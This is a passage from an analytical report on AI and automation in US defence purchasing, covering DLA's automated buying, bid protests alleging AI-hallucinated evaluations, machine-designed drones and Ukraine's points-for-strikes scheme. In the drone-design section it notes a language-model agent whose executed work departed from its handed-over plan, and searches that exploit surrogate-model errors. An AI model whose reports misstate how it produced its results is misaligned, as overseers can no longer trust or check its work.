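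The Defense Logistics Agency's *13.003 Policy* (2024) makes every item a candidate for automated solicitation unless it falls into an excluded group, such as services or goods without a national stock number. To take an individual purchase out of the automated process and involve a human buyer, an office covered by the policy must record a reason and get approval from a senior contracting official.

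People oversee the process as a whole instead. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive* (2000), in its January 2026 revision, provides for checks on the pricing logic, training for contracting officers, analysis of price trends and reviews of completed automated awards. This seems sensible for headlamps, because buyers can return a bad batch and order from another supplier next time. It would be a poor way to buy the 2,000 reconnaissance drones, because the platoons might already have the drones by the time anyone reviewed the award.

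### Forecasting what the forces will need

DLA's use of machine learning is clearer in forecasting. A demand model uses records such as past orders to estimate how many propellers or fuel pumps the forces will want. A supply-risk model estimates which suppliers might fail to deliver. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) reports that DLA had more than 55 models in production, testing or use, in areas including demand forecasting and supply risk. The article does not give the number in daily use or specify whether a planner approves each forecast before DLA acts on it.

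Forecasts are easy to check eventually, because stock runs out or piles up when they are wrong, so even an uninterpretable forecasting model is fairly safe in peacetime. But a war would change what the forces use and how fast they use it, and a model trained mostly on peacetime orders could be badly wrong when shortages matter most.

DLA's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told a conference that the agency had focused on "deterministic models", which he associated with high confidence in their output. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. This makes it easier to test, but not necessarily understandable or correct. For example, a deterministic neural network with a billion parameters can be hard to understand and can repeat the same wrong forecast.

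Roberts also said that DLA handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. That is far more than the roughly 400 awards a day in Perry's figures, so most are presumably orders under existing contracts. If a learned forecast sets the quantity and an automated system places the order, each order could follow the written rules perfectly, but nobody could read the model to find out why DLA was buying 900 pumps. A planner who reviews the quantities before the orders go out would prevent most of this problem.

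### Are DLA's 200 bots agents?

*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026, citing the chief information officer, that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the American military. Read literally, this would mean that nearly 200 AI systems were planning and carrying out tasks there by themselves.

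Most of Konkel's bots are probably ordinary scripts. *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), an article DLA published ten months earlier, also gave a figure of "nearly 200", but for robotic process automations, and counted the agency's AI models separately, at about 56. Since the figures match, Konkel's bots and Molinaro's automations seem to be largely the same things, although DLA has been adding automations and may have built language models into some of them during 2026.

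*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) supports this reading. It describes a team at DLA Weapons Support whose bots follow "repetitive, rule-based workflows". The bots notify suppliers, fetch proof of delivery, generate reports and tidy up records after an award. Employees who know the procedure map it out, build the bot and test it before it goes live. The team's bots processed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or around 14 minutes a record, which is about how long a person takes to copy details from one system to another and send an email.

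DLA's use of bots that run on their own is not new either. An earlier DVIDS article, *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency*, counted 109 processes with bots since 2018, of which 86 needed no human interaction. Molinaro estimates that all the automations together save 300,000 hours a year, or about 1,500 hours per bot, which is less than one full-time job.

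Roberts himself has distinguished automation from AI. Mahoney (2026), in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, reported that in February 2026 he praised the output of automated bots but said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy. In March, in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he spoke of a "digital employee" as something still to come. In August, Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, quoted the head of DLA's new modernisation centre describing agents that flag problems in the background as a next step. Her deputy said that agents had already proven their worth, so DLA may well have had some by then, but a total of 200 is hard to reconcile with this timeline.

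An employee can find and correct a faulty step in a script. A scripted bot therefore makes an organisation harder to understand mainly when people forget it exists or when the person who built it leaves.

### How much do the machines decide?

These systems fall roughly on a scale, from clerical help, through recommendation, to action without case-by-case approval.

| System | Place on the scale | Kind of software | Does a person approve each case? |
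|---|---|---|---|
| DLA Energy's solicitation generator | Clerical help | AI, type not specified | Yes, a specialist finishes the draft |
| Army MAX | Clerical help, with some checking of requirements | AI within a fixed workflow | Unclear for public notices |
| DORA | Clerical help | Scripted | Yes |
| Eudia's document review | Recommendation | AI trained on regulations and past contracts | Yes |
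| Special Operations Command's proposal tool | Recommendation | Generative AI, according to Burr & Forman | Yes, for final judgements |
| Task Force 401's "tech arsenal" | Recommendation | AI agents | Yes, officials decide what to buy |
| DLA's forecasting models | At least recommendation | Machine learning | Unclear |
| DLA's office bots | Action, mostly on routine records | Mostly scripted | Often no |
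| DLA's automated buying | Action, including contract awards | Rules in PACE; no machine learning reported since | Often no |

A system's place on this scale is a poor guide to how much it matters. A bot that files 10,000 delivery receipts unsupervised has less influence on the armed forces than one ranked table of radars that a general reads before spending the budget. Systems that only make recommendations also differ in how much room they leave for human judgement. An official who gets three options and a week to test them can check the advice much more thoroughly than one who gets a single option and has to decide that afternoon.

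In the United States, the systems that award contracts without human involvement generally follow rules people can read, and the systems people can't read mostly advise, at least for now. This is reassuring, but audits and bid protests make a lot of detail public there, and Britain, India or China may not have set the same limits on what these systems decide. Ukraine, for instance, lets units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new drones, so a formula influences what gets bought without evaluating any bids.

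American defence purchasing could also become more automated. OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award* reports that DLA has paid for a one-year, $13.6 million project to bring AI and machine learning into the Procurement Integrated Enterprise Environment, a contracting system used across the department. Only one company bid. Roberts told the conference that the next step for DLA's automated orders was to keep them moving without having to "kick out for a human to go and fix it".

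PACE leaves difficult orders to people, who had to step in on 205,270 of its 538,574 awards, according to the inspector general. Most often, the software had picked a supplier but stopped, usually because of the price. Fixed rules have already failed on these orders, so a language model or an agent would be the obvious tool to try next. Mahoney reported that Roberts wants AI to be a "decision enabler, not a decision maker". But if an agent settles these orders without a buyer's review, DLA will have left the purchases that most needed human judgement to its hardest-to-understand software.

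## What happened when a bidder said AI had misjudged its proposal?

At least two bidders for American defence contracts have alleged that an agency improperly used AI to evaluate their proposals, but neither has established that AI played any part. The better documented case involves TRAX International, which lost an Army contract worth roughly $450 million.

### Nine strengths against five

The contract was for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US military tests missiles, drones and other weapons. The Army asked for proposals in May 2025 and received three. It told bidders that "mission capability", meaning how well a company would manage, staff and take over the work, would count most. Cost would count for much less than the other factors combined.

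TRAX bid $419,992,258, and Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, bid $449,372,096. Both earned the top rating, "Outstanding", for mission capability, so the selection authority compared the individual findings in each evaluation, according to GAO's decision of 14 May 2026.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing (the more important half of mission capability) | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
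| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Evaluated cost | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The selection authority saw no meaningful difference between the companies' past performance or their plans for using small businesses. He decided that Southwest Range's technical advantage was worth paying about 7 percent more for.

A premium like this isn't suspicious in itself. The same two companies had recently been in opposite positions in a competition to support three Army test centres. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reported that TRAX won with a $780 million bid against Southwest Range's $725 million. GAO let the award stand because the Army had reasonably preferred TRAX's management.

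### The weakness that wasn't in the proposal

The evaluators recorded one weakness in TRAX's proposal, concerning its plan for the people already working at the range. They wrote that TRAX planned to fit these staff into its organisation by mirroring the range's structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that its plan for the existing staff did not include it. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake, but called the error harmless.

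GAO agreed with the Army. A protester has to show "competitive prejudice", meaning that without the agency's error it would have had a substantial chance of winning. GAO noted that the selection authority listed the weakness when he described the two evaluations but did not mention it when he explained why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also fell under the less important half of mission capability. Without it, Southwest Range would still have had nine strengths, five of them significant, against TRAX's five strengths, one of them significant.

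That reasoning seems sound, but it depends on the written explanation being complete. An official who reads that a bidder has a weakness may think slightly less of the bidder without writing that down. GAO also didn't discuss whether TRAX would still have been rated "Good" instead of "Outstanding" for continuity if the board had never recorded the weakness.

TRAX also challenged strengths that the board had credited to its rival, Southwest Range, and GAO checked several of them against the proposals. The board had praised Southwest Range for planning to keep all the existing staff, but TRAX pointed out that the proposal gave a figure of 97 percent. GAO read the surrounding pages and found that the board was correct, because the 97 percent described how many people the company had kept when the previous contract began in December 2019. In a dispute over which company had fewer layers of management,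 GAO compared the two organisation charts. GAO could make these checks without knowing whether a chatbot had written the findings.

GAO's decision doesn't mention AI in its main text or its six footnotes. In one footnote, GAO records that TRAX accused the evaluation board's chair of bias and then withdrew the accusation. In another, GAO says it considered other arguments that it doesn't discuss, so TRAX may have raised AI at that stage.

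### What TRAX alleges

In late July 2026 TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, asking it to make the Army re-evaluate the bids and choose again. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, TRAX alleges that the Army used AI that "hallucinated" several times, generating plausible but false statements that made TRAX's bid look weaker than its rival's. TRAX's example is the weakness that the Army had already conceded. The company calls it a "classic AI hallucination, with made-up references to TRAX's proposal", and says that nobody on the evaluation board checked it. The Army declined to comment on the case.

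According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, TRAX says the Army denied that the selection authority had used AI to evaluate proposals but "refused to say" whether the board had. TRAX also argues that the selection authority simply adopted the board's findings. If so, the Army's denial could be true even if he based the $449 million award on text written by AI.

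So far, the Army has conceded that the weakness was wrong, and GAO has found that it made no difference. The claim that AI produced it is TRAX's inference. A language model summarising a long proposal could easily attach the word "mirroring" to the wrong section, but so could a tired evaluator with three proposals to read. Invented references would be better evidence, since people seldom make those up, but GAO's decision doesn't describe any. (GAO's decision gives the price difference as $29,379,878, although the two prices it prints differ by $29,379,838. Nobody would conclude from this that a machine wrote it.)

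The Army's alleged refusal to answer is also weak evidence. Lawyers in a dispute rarely volunteer information, and the Army might not know whether an evaluator had opened a chatbot. But the Army did respond in detail to another TRAX complaint, that Southwest Range would end up testing its own affiliates' products. A contracting officer obtained sworn declarations from two company officers, collected a list of equipment the affiliates had delivered to the military, and asked staff at the range whether they had tested any of it. Checking whether a few board members had used AI would surely be easier.

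The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, TRAX may be able to demand documents about the board's use of AI. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, thinks agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. That seems too strong, since a protester normally has to show that the agency acted unreasonably, which other lawyers expected TRAX to find difficult.

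### Salient CRGT's abandoned allegation

An earlier protester raised AI directly with GAO and had no more success. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency was buying cloud services for the system that handles federal background checks. Salient CRGT bid about $550 million and lost to Omni Fed, which bid about $472 million. Among many other complaints, Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators.

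The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient's next filing didn't respond to this. In *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), GAO therefore treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it, mentioning it only in a footnote and making no finding about whether anyone had used AI.

GAO gives no reason for Salient's silence. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, the contractors' lawyer David Timm attributes it to a lack of evidence, and his firm, Burr & Forman, draws the same conclusion more cautiously. They may be right, though Salient may also have had no good grounds for the allegation. The agency's answer would have been hard to rebut in any case, because an evaluator who reads a chatbot's summary of a proposal is still a human evaluator. The answer could therefore be true even if AI had done much of the reading.

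Even proof of an AI error might not have helped Salient. The agency had given it the lowest rating on two technical factors. GAO reasoned that if Salient had deserved the highest rating on both, it would only have matched Omni Fed's ratings, while costing nearly $78 million more. Another bidder with top ratings and a higher price than Omni Fed's had already lost. GAO could therefore deny the protest without deciding whether Salient's ratings were right. This is sensible if the aim is to settle who gets the contract, but it means a protest can end without anyone checking whether the evaluators, or their software, interpreted the proposal correctly.

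### What judges can find in the record

The Court of Federal Claims asks whether an award was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that don't make sense given the evidence. Judges don't rescore the bids. In *Govcio, LLC v. United States*, a dispute over a tax-agency contract, the court said its review was limited to the justifications in the administrative record, the file of documents behind the agency's decision. GAO also leaves the scoring to the agency and asks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria.

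These reviews can catch an agency that hasn't explained its decision. In January 2026 the court blocked an Army aviation and missile order because the technical evaluation contained too little explanation for a judge to review, according to a procurement lawyer's article, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026).

They can also catch a false finding if it affected the decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency chose between bidders partly because it believed that one of them, SOS International, had referred to antiquated networks in its proposal. GAO found no reasonable basis for this belief in the record, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*. GAO upheld the protests in *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) because the agency had relied on the belief to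 decide which proposal was technically best. The weakness wrongly attributed to TRAX looks like a similar mistake, but the Army's selection authority did not include it in his reasons.

A hallucination about a bidder's own proposal is in some ways easy to catch, because the bidder knows the proposal better than anyone and will notice a false statement if it gets to read it. A strength that the tool overlooked is harder to spot because there is no false statement to notice. A bidder that complains of unequal treatment must also show that its rival got credit for something nearly identical, and if the overlooked strength is an unusual idea, the rival's proposal may contain nothing like it.

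Judges will probably find it hardest to detect a well-written evaluation that no person thought through. A language model can produce pages of fluent reasoning that cite the right criteria and the right parts of the proposal, which is the sort of document that survives this kind of review. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* notes that agencies tend to lose protests when they fail to document their decisions, and predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably succeed for the same reason. Agencies might respond by having AI write longer justifications, which would make their awards safer in court without helping officials understand them any better.

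### A long justification by an unknown author

The Army's justification for the White Sands award runs to at least 41 pages. One of its findings is that Southwest Range had a streamlined management structure. Anyone with access to the file can read the reason for that finding and check it against the company's organisation chart. But TRAX says the record the Army gave GAO doesn't show whether a board member or an AI tool identified the strengths TRAX challenged. If TRAX is right, readers can't trace those findings to their source, even though the justification is long and orderly.

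The award may not be fully explainable either. If a tool picked out the strengths, the document gives the selection authority's reasons for preferring the bidder with more of them, but not what led the tool to choose those strengths over others. If people did all the work, there is still no public explanation of how the report came to include a weakness based on something TRAX hadn't proposed.

TRAX was able to contest the findings. It discovered the false weakness and got the Army to admit the mistake, although the award stood. That is more than many losing bidders achieve, and it didn't require anyone to know who had written the finding.

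It could still be important to know whether a person or an AI tool made the mistake. An evaluator who misreads a page probably affects only that contract, but a tool that drafts findings for twenty boards may make the same kind of mistake on all of them. An agency that treats each mistake as a separate human error will never look for the pattern.

### How a bidder would find out

Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network, pointed out that using AI to check whether a proposal complies with the instructions is different from using it to evaluate the proposal. A losing bidder who is told that a board used AI to find weaknesses can ask which tool it was, what the evaluators typed into it, and what they did to check the output. But the answers may no longer exist if the tool, like Special Operations Command's, doesn't save its reports.

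In July 2026 Timm could find only a handful of solicitations in which agencies warned that evaluators might use generative AI. All were from defence agencies, even though White House rules on "high-impact" AI exempt the Pentagon. Chvotkin hoped for better disclosure but expected an agency to tell bidders "a little bit, but not a lot."

If an agency doesn't disclose that it used AI, bidders have to look for clues. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) suggests watching for repetitive phrasing, generic criticisms such as "lacks sufficient detail", and descriptions that don't match the proposal. These signs are weak evidence, because busy officials wrote like this long before chatbots. A chatbot prompt left in an evaluator's notes would be much stronger evidence, but a bidder is unlikely to see the notes without first bringing a protest.

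Bidders' lawyers also use AI, sometimes badly. JD Supra's *Beware the “Hallmarks” of AI* warns them about a GAO decision that dealt with signs of AI in a protester's own filing. GAO can check whether a legal case cited in a filing exists, but it can't look up whether an evaluator pasted a proposal into an unapproved chatbot at home. If the evaluator kept no copy, the agency may not be able to find out either.

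All this makes it very hard to estimate how often AI misjudges bids. Two allegations are very few compared with all the protests filed each year, but a bidder will only complain if it loses and notices something wrong. If AI credits a company with a strength it doesn't have, the company has no reason to mention it. But losing bidders now have an incentive to blame AI for any odd mistake, so allegations could multiply even if evaluators don't use AI more. A useful estimate would require knowing how many boards use AI and how often boards make the same errors without it, and neither protest includes those figures.

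The TRAX suit may not settle what happened at White Sands, because a judge could agree with GAO that the false weakness made no difference to the award and rule without finding out who or what wrote it.

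## How do machines design drones, and can engineers explain the designs?

A claim about a wing is harder for an evaluation board to check than a claim about a bidder's staff, which the board can look up in the proposal. If a program designed the wing, even the bidder's engineers may not know why it has that shape. How much they can find out depends partly on how the program searched for the design.

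### From 100,000 candidates to a shortlist

Suppose a company wants to design the Army's 2,000 reconnaissance drones this way. Its engineers first list what the program can change, such as wing length, the number of propellers, and the choice of motors and batteries. The program proposes a combination, and a simulator estimates how long that drone would fly. The program uses the estimate to try to find a better combination, and repeats this thousands of times.

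Good simulators are slow, however. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared design methods on aircraft wings, and each airflow simulation took about 30 processor-core hours. Engineers therefore train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, to predict the simulator's results. The surrogate for these wings took about a second. The program can try thousands of designs on the surrogate and send only the most promising to the full simulator. Engineers then build and fly a few of the best.

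DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded early work on this approach through its Symbiotic Design programme, which ran from about 2020 to 2024. It wanted to get from first idea to deployment in months instead of years. DARPA argued in *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* that engineers who are short of time stick to familiar designs and miss unconventional ones that might perform better.

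In *Design of Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Transformer Surrogate Models*, Cobb, Roy and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to screen designs for electric drones. Their generator could assemble hundreds of thousands of designs in minutes, but most couldn't fly. Of the 6,352 they fully simulated, only 794 could hover. They trained a surrogate model on those results to predict how new designs would perform, then used it to narrow 100,000 new designs to 21,800. They simulated 6,621 of these, and half could hover. Simulating all 100,000 would have taken at least 278 days of computing, compared with about 61 for the 21,800.

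In tests at the chosen setting, the surrogate also rejected about 12 percent of the designs that could hover. Engineers never saw the rejected designs, which may have included the best drone in the batch.

People made many of the important choices. They wrote the rules for joining parts and picked hovering as the goal. For *AircraftVerse*, a later collection of 27,714 designs, Cobb, Roy and colleagues (2023) limited the generator to 16 propellers and 12 wings and favoured symmetrical layouts, which are easier to control. Yu and Incer describe a similar division of labour, in which designers narrow the options and software searches those that remain.

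The searches produced some strange designs, including a drone with thirteen propellers that hovered for 204 seconds in simulation. A drone that can hover so briefly has little practical use, but a human designer probably wouldn't have tried it. In *DARPA SDCPS*, Vardhan, another researcher on the programme, reports cutting drag by 46 percent in work on underwater vehicles. How impressive that is depends on how good the original hull was.

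### How the program picks the next design

An evolutionary search scores a batch of designs, keeps the best, makes random changes to them and repeats the process. It leaves a record of which designs came from which, so an engineer can see, for example, that the wings grew longer in the fortieth generation and that the score went up. But there is no reasoning behind the longer wings for the engineer to find, because they came from a random change that happened to help.

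Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose which designs to test. The model predicts a score for every possible design and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tests a design that is likely to score well or whose result would improve the model a lot. An engineer can read both numbers and see why the program ran each test, which the other methods don't usually allow. The method works poorly when there are many choices and few tests. One version in *WingBench* had 38 variables to set, 32 simulations to learn from and no surrogate. At a normal load, its wings produced about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while the best methods reached 33.

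Generative models work like image generators. Engineers train them on existing shapes, then ask for a new one that meets a specification. The model produces a finished shape with no record of earlier versions or rejected alternatives. Such models often depend on a surrogate too. *Condition-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network for Aerodynamic Configuration Design of Commercial Aircraft* (2026) reports that its method's designs generally met their targets more closely when the surrogate was more accurate.

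Language-model agents can run engineering software. In *WingBench*, an agent could study past designs, write code, run an evolutionary search and submit wings for simulation. After 32 simulations, it matched the best conventional method at a normal load, although Yang and colleagues didn't give the agent and the conventional method the same computing power or starting information.

Agents leave the most detailed written record of their work. One noticed that the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic, so it added a penalty for wings that differed a lot from the existing data. The lift-to-drag ratio then rose from 33.15 to 33.40. Any engineer would understand that step. However, the written record doesn't always give the real reason for a design. Some agents had to plan before acting, and 20 of the 120 plans they handed over mentioned placeholders. In one run, the part of the agent that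 carried out the plans replaced the placeholders with its own ideas, which worked, so the plan alone would not have explained where the wing came from.

Engineers may not be able to explain their choice of method either. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on 103 design tasks and found that a method's performance on one kind of task barely predicted its performance on another. When the task was to shape a "collaborative combat aircraft", a drone that fights alongside crewed jets, a language-model method easily beat the conventional ones. The researchers suggested that the large number of possible shapes might be the reason, but said they would need to study it further.

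### Why the best score is too good to be true

When a program picks the design with the highest simulator score, that score tends to be higher than the design's true quality, even if the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus an error that follows the same curve.

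Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of about 2.2. Because quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, on average half of a high score is error, and the winner's true quality is about 1.1. The best of 1,000 lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 4.6 and has a true quality of about 2.3.

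Suppose the average candidate drone flies for 40 minutes and each point is worth 5 minutes. The best of 10 candidates is predicted to fly for 51 minutes but flies for only 45. The best of 1,000 is predicted to fly for 63 minutes but flies for only 51. The larger search finds a better drone, but it also doubles the overestimate, from 6 minutes to 12.

Engineers can tolerate this kind of error. If they know the two spreads, they can halve the score, and the highest-scoring design is still their best choice.

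Rare large errors are worse. Suppose the simulator also wrongly adds 10 points to one design in a hundred. A batch of 10 probably contains no such design, but a batch of 1,000 contains about ten. One of those will almost certainly get the top score, because hardly anything else scores above 5. The program is then in effect choosing the best of about ten designs, even though it searched 1,000.

| Designs searched | Simulator's errors | Average winning score | Average true worth |
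|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | Ordinary, plus 10 points on 1 in 100 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary, plus 10 points on 1 in 100 | about 12 | 1.1 |

With rare large errors, searching a hundred times as many designs barely improves the result, and discounting the score by half no longer helps. In this example an engineer would probably notice the error, since the winning design would have a predicted flight time of about 100 minutes. But a design with an error of 5 points would also win nearly every time, and an engineer might mistake its predicted 75 minutes for a breakthrough.

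Real programs can find these errors by chance, but many are also led to them because they follow rising scores. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes "adversarial designs", which score far better on a surrogate than they would under the real physics. They can exist because a surrogate may be badly wrong about shapes unlike any in its training data, and those are the shapes that a search for unconventional designs explores.

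One method in *WingBench* ran full simulations of the 32 wings that the surrogate rated highest. The simulator gave a usable result for none of them at light loads, 26 percent at normal loads and 37 percent at heavy loads. When a similar method used each result to decide what to propose next, the rate rose to 77 percent at normal and heavy loads, but only 4 percent at light loads. A failed simulation shows only that the software couldn't produce an answer, so the wing might still fly. The surrogate was still useful, because the top-rated wings that did give usable results were slightly better on average than those from the second method.

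Fazliani and colleagues found a more obvious case when they asked for a car with low drag. Every method produced one with an excellent predicted score and an unrealistic, drooping rear end. The team suggested fixing this with a rule about ground clearance. People know what the back of a car should look like, but few could tell by eye that a combat drone's wing was wrong. In another of the team's tasks, the surrogate's result for the best wing cross-section differed from a standard simulator's by about 9 percent, which is easy to miss.

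Combining several surrogates doesn't always help. *EngiBench* (2025) tried this on electronic circuits, and the designs that looked best still performed very differently in the simulator. Better training examples may help more. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), one search improved a wing section for a while and then made it worse. A surrogate trained on examples from a generative model matched the simulator much more closely and led to a better shape.

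Full simulation catches a surrogate's mistakes, but it has its own errors, and a program that runs enough full simulations could start to exploit them. A flight test is much harder to exploit, because engineers fly only a few designs and the airflow is real rather than simulated.

### Two aircraft that flew in 2026

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, used AI to help design Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle about 11 feet tall. It is meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. AI tools designed its internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026).

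Daniel Turner, the project's lead at Sandia National Laboratories, explained the process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without letting it heat up. The AI then ran the simulation models, compared the results and presented "a variety of options". People set the goals and presumably chose among the options. NNSA (2026) said the approach kept "human judgment firmly at the center", but gave no example of an option the engineers rejected or of their reasons for rejecting it.

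In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet and recovered one. NNSA called both flights successful. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and its sensors worked, but they could show much less about heat, because an object falling from that height never gets near the speed of a warhead. The team relied heavily on a supercomputer model to study heat, though it also used Sandia's wind tunnels.

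NNSA claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia says development took five months instead of about two years, which would make it nearly five times faster. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. The team 3D-printed the body as seven nested pieces at the same time, which would have saved a lot of time and money whether or not AI had designed them. Sandia built the vehicle as a demonstrator and doesn't plan to produce it.

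The other aircraft is closer to the Army's hypothetical purchase. In July 2026 a small battery-powered drone flew for 8 hours, 41 minutes and 43 seconds over the California desert, beating the previous record for its class by 50 minutes, according to Grant (2026), in *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight*. The Army has sent the data to Guinness to verify. Someone designed the drone in under ten minutes by typing prompts into software called Prometheus, and three people assembled it on site. The body was 3D-printed, the motors came from an Army depot, and a company supplied the battery.

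The flight is impressive, and its result doesn't depend on trusting a simulator, but it is weak evidence about AI. Grant describes Prometheus as "adaptability software", never as AI, and doesn't specify which features it chose. The software may have designed a whole new airframe or only lengthened the wings of a standard one. The flight also tested only one drone, in July heat, so it doesn't show how the drone would cope with jamming, cold weather or a week in a backpack.

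The ten-minute design dates back to at least 2024. That year, an Air Force team went from design to launch in under 24 hours, Slayton (2024) reported in *Air Force team designs, 3D prints, launches new drone*. Automated software from Titan Dynamics drew the body in under ten minutes, according to ExecutiveGov. Casem (2026), in *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2*, lists designing, building and flying a drone in a single day among the skills demonstrated at the event where the 2026 record was set.

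### What engineers can still explain

A machine-designed drone is still a physical object that engineers can take apart. Each design in *AircraftVerse* comes with a tree of its parts, a 3D model and its simulated performance. An engineer can look up the motor, measure the wing, work out the stresses and run a different simulator without knowing how the program found the design.

Engineers can also experiment on the design. To find out why the strange drone has thirteen propellers, they can remove one, rebalance the drone and simulate it again. With a surrogate model, they could try hundreds of such changes in an afternoon. This may teach them more than asking a human designer, who might have forgotten the reason or retired. Charles River Analytics, which built a tool under the DARPA programme for exploring AI-generated designs, says design teams used it to see what kinds of aircraft would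 turn more sharply.

Explaining why this design beat the others is harder. It got the highest score, but that doesn't help much. An engineer can trace a score from the full simulator to the forces on the wing. But if a competing design was rejected at the surrogate stage, the only recorded reason may be a low score from a neural network. In the worked example, two designs score 4.61 and 4.58. That gap is far smaller than the simulator's error, so there may be no engineering reason for the result, and the winner was probably just lucky.

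Engineers may also not know where the design will fail outside the conditions it was scored on. *WingBench* scored each wing at three speeds, but not on whether it could survive a hailstorm or rough handling by soldiers. The program could therefore remove strength the wing needs, as in the earlier example of the car and its crash tests.

Machine learning can also help testers look for failures. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) used a surrogate model to find arrangements of obstacles that a self-flying drone might pass too closely. The share of simulated tests that exposed a critical case rose from about 10 percent to 42 percent, but the model's predictions transferred less well to missions with different flight paths.

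Much of this is also true of ordinary engineering. Engineers relied on wind tunnels and rules of thumb long before they had computers. Human teams also pick the proposal that looks best and then find that it performs worse than expected. But they compare a few dozen proposals rather than 100,000, so they overestimate the winner by less and can usually find someone who remembers the runner-up. They also have decades of accidents and repairs to show them where conventional wings break, which they don't have for a really new shape.

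For a small drone, the difference from ordinary engineering seems modest. The Army can fly fifty of them in the rain, crash a few and find most of the serious flaws without understanding the search that produced the design. The difference matters much more for a warhead or a combat aircraft, which are hard to test in the conditions they are built for. Engineers then have to trust the simulator, and a powerful search is good at finding designs that score well because the simulator is wrong.

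Whether engineers can explain a design would also matter more if machines took over the checking. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes language-model agents that run detailed simulations of a fusion fuel capsule, build their own surrogate model from the results, interpret its plots and improve the design, with no person involved between steps. People can still rerun the simulations themselves, but if they stopped, they would be judging designs only by reported results, as people come to do in Christiano's story.

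A buyer usually knows less about a drone's design than the maker's engineers. Suppose the motor in an Army drone goes out of stock, and a sergeant wants to fit a slightly heavier one. This would probably be fine if the drone had generous margins, but if a program had cut its weight as far as possible, somebody would have to run the simulations again, and the company may own the software and the search records.

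## What happens when battlefield results decide what is bought next?

A buyer can count a drone's hits without understanding the reasoning behind its design. Ukraine bases part of its weapons buying on such counts. Since August 2024, its drone units have earned points for confirmed strikes and can exchange those points for more drones. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk said in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). He runs Brave1, the government agency that created the scheme.

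### From a video to a delivery

A Ukrainian unit that hits a target uploads its footage to DELTA, the armed forces' digital map of the battlefield. Each claimed hit needs at least two videos, for example one from the attack drone and one of the aftermath from a surveillance drone. Experts in Kyiv then check the time stamps and the damage, as Barker (2025) reported in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*.

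The Ukrainian cabinet agrees how many points each kind of target is worth, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). The values are officially secret, but many have come out. In autumn 2025 a unit got 12 points for killing a soldier, 25 for killing a drone pilot, 40 for destroying a tank and 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier, since Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. These figures may not be exact, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at eight points that August.

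Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue where they order products from manufacturers. The state handles payment and delivery through a purchasing system called DOT-Chain Defence. Soldiers told Forces News that they can phone a manufacturer late at night to sort out a problem.

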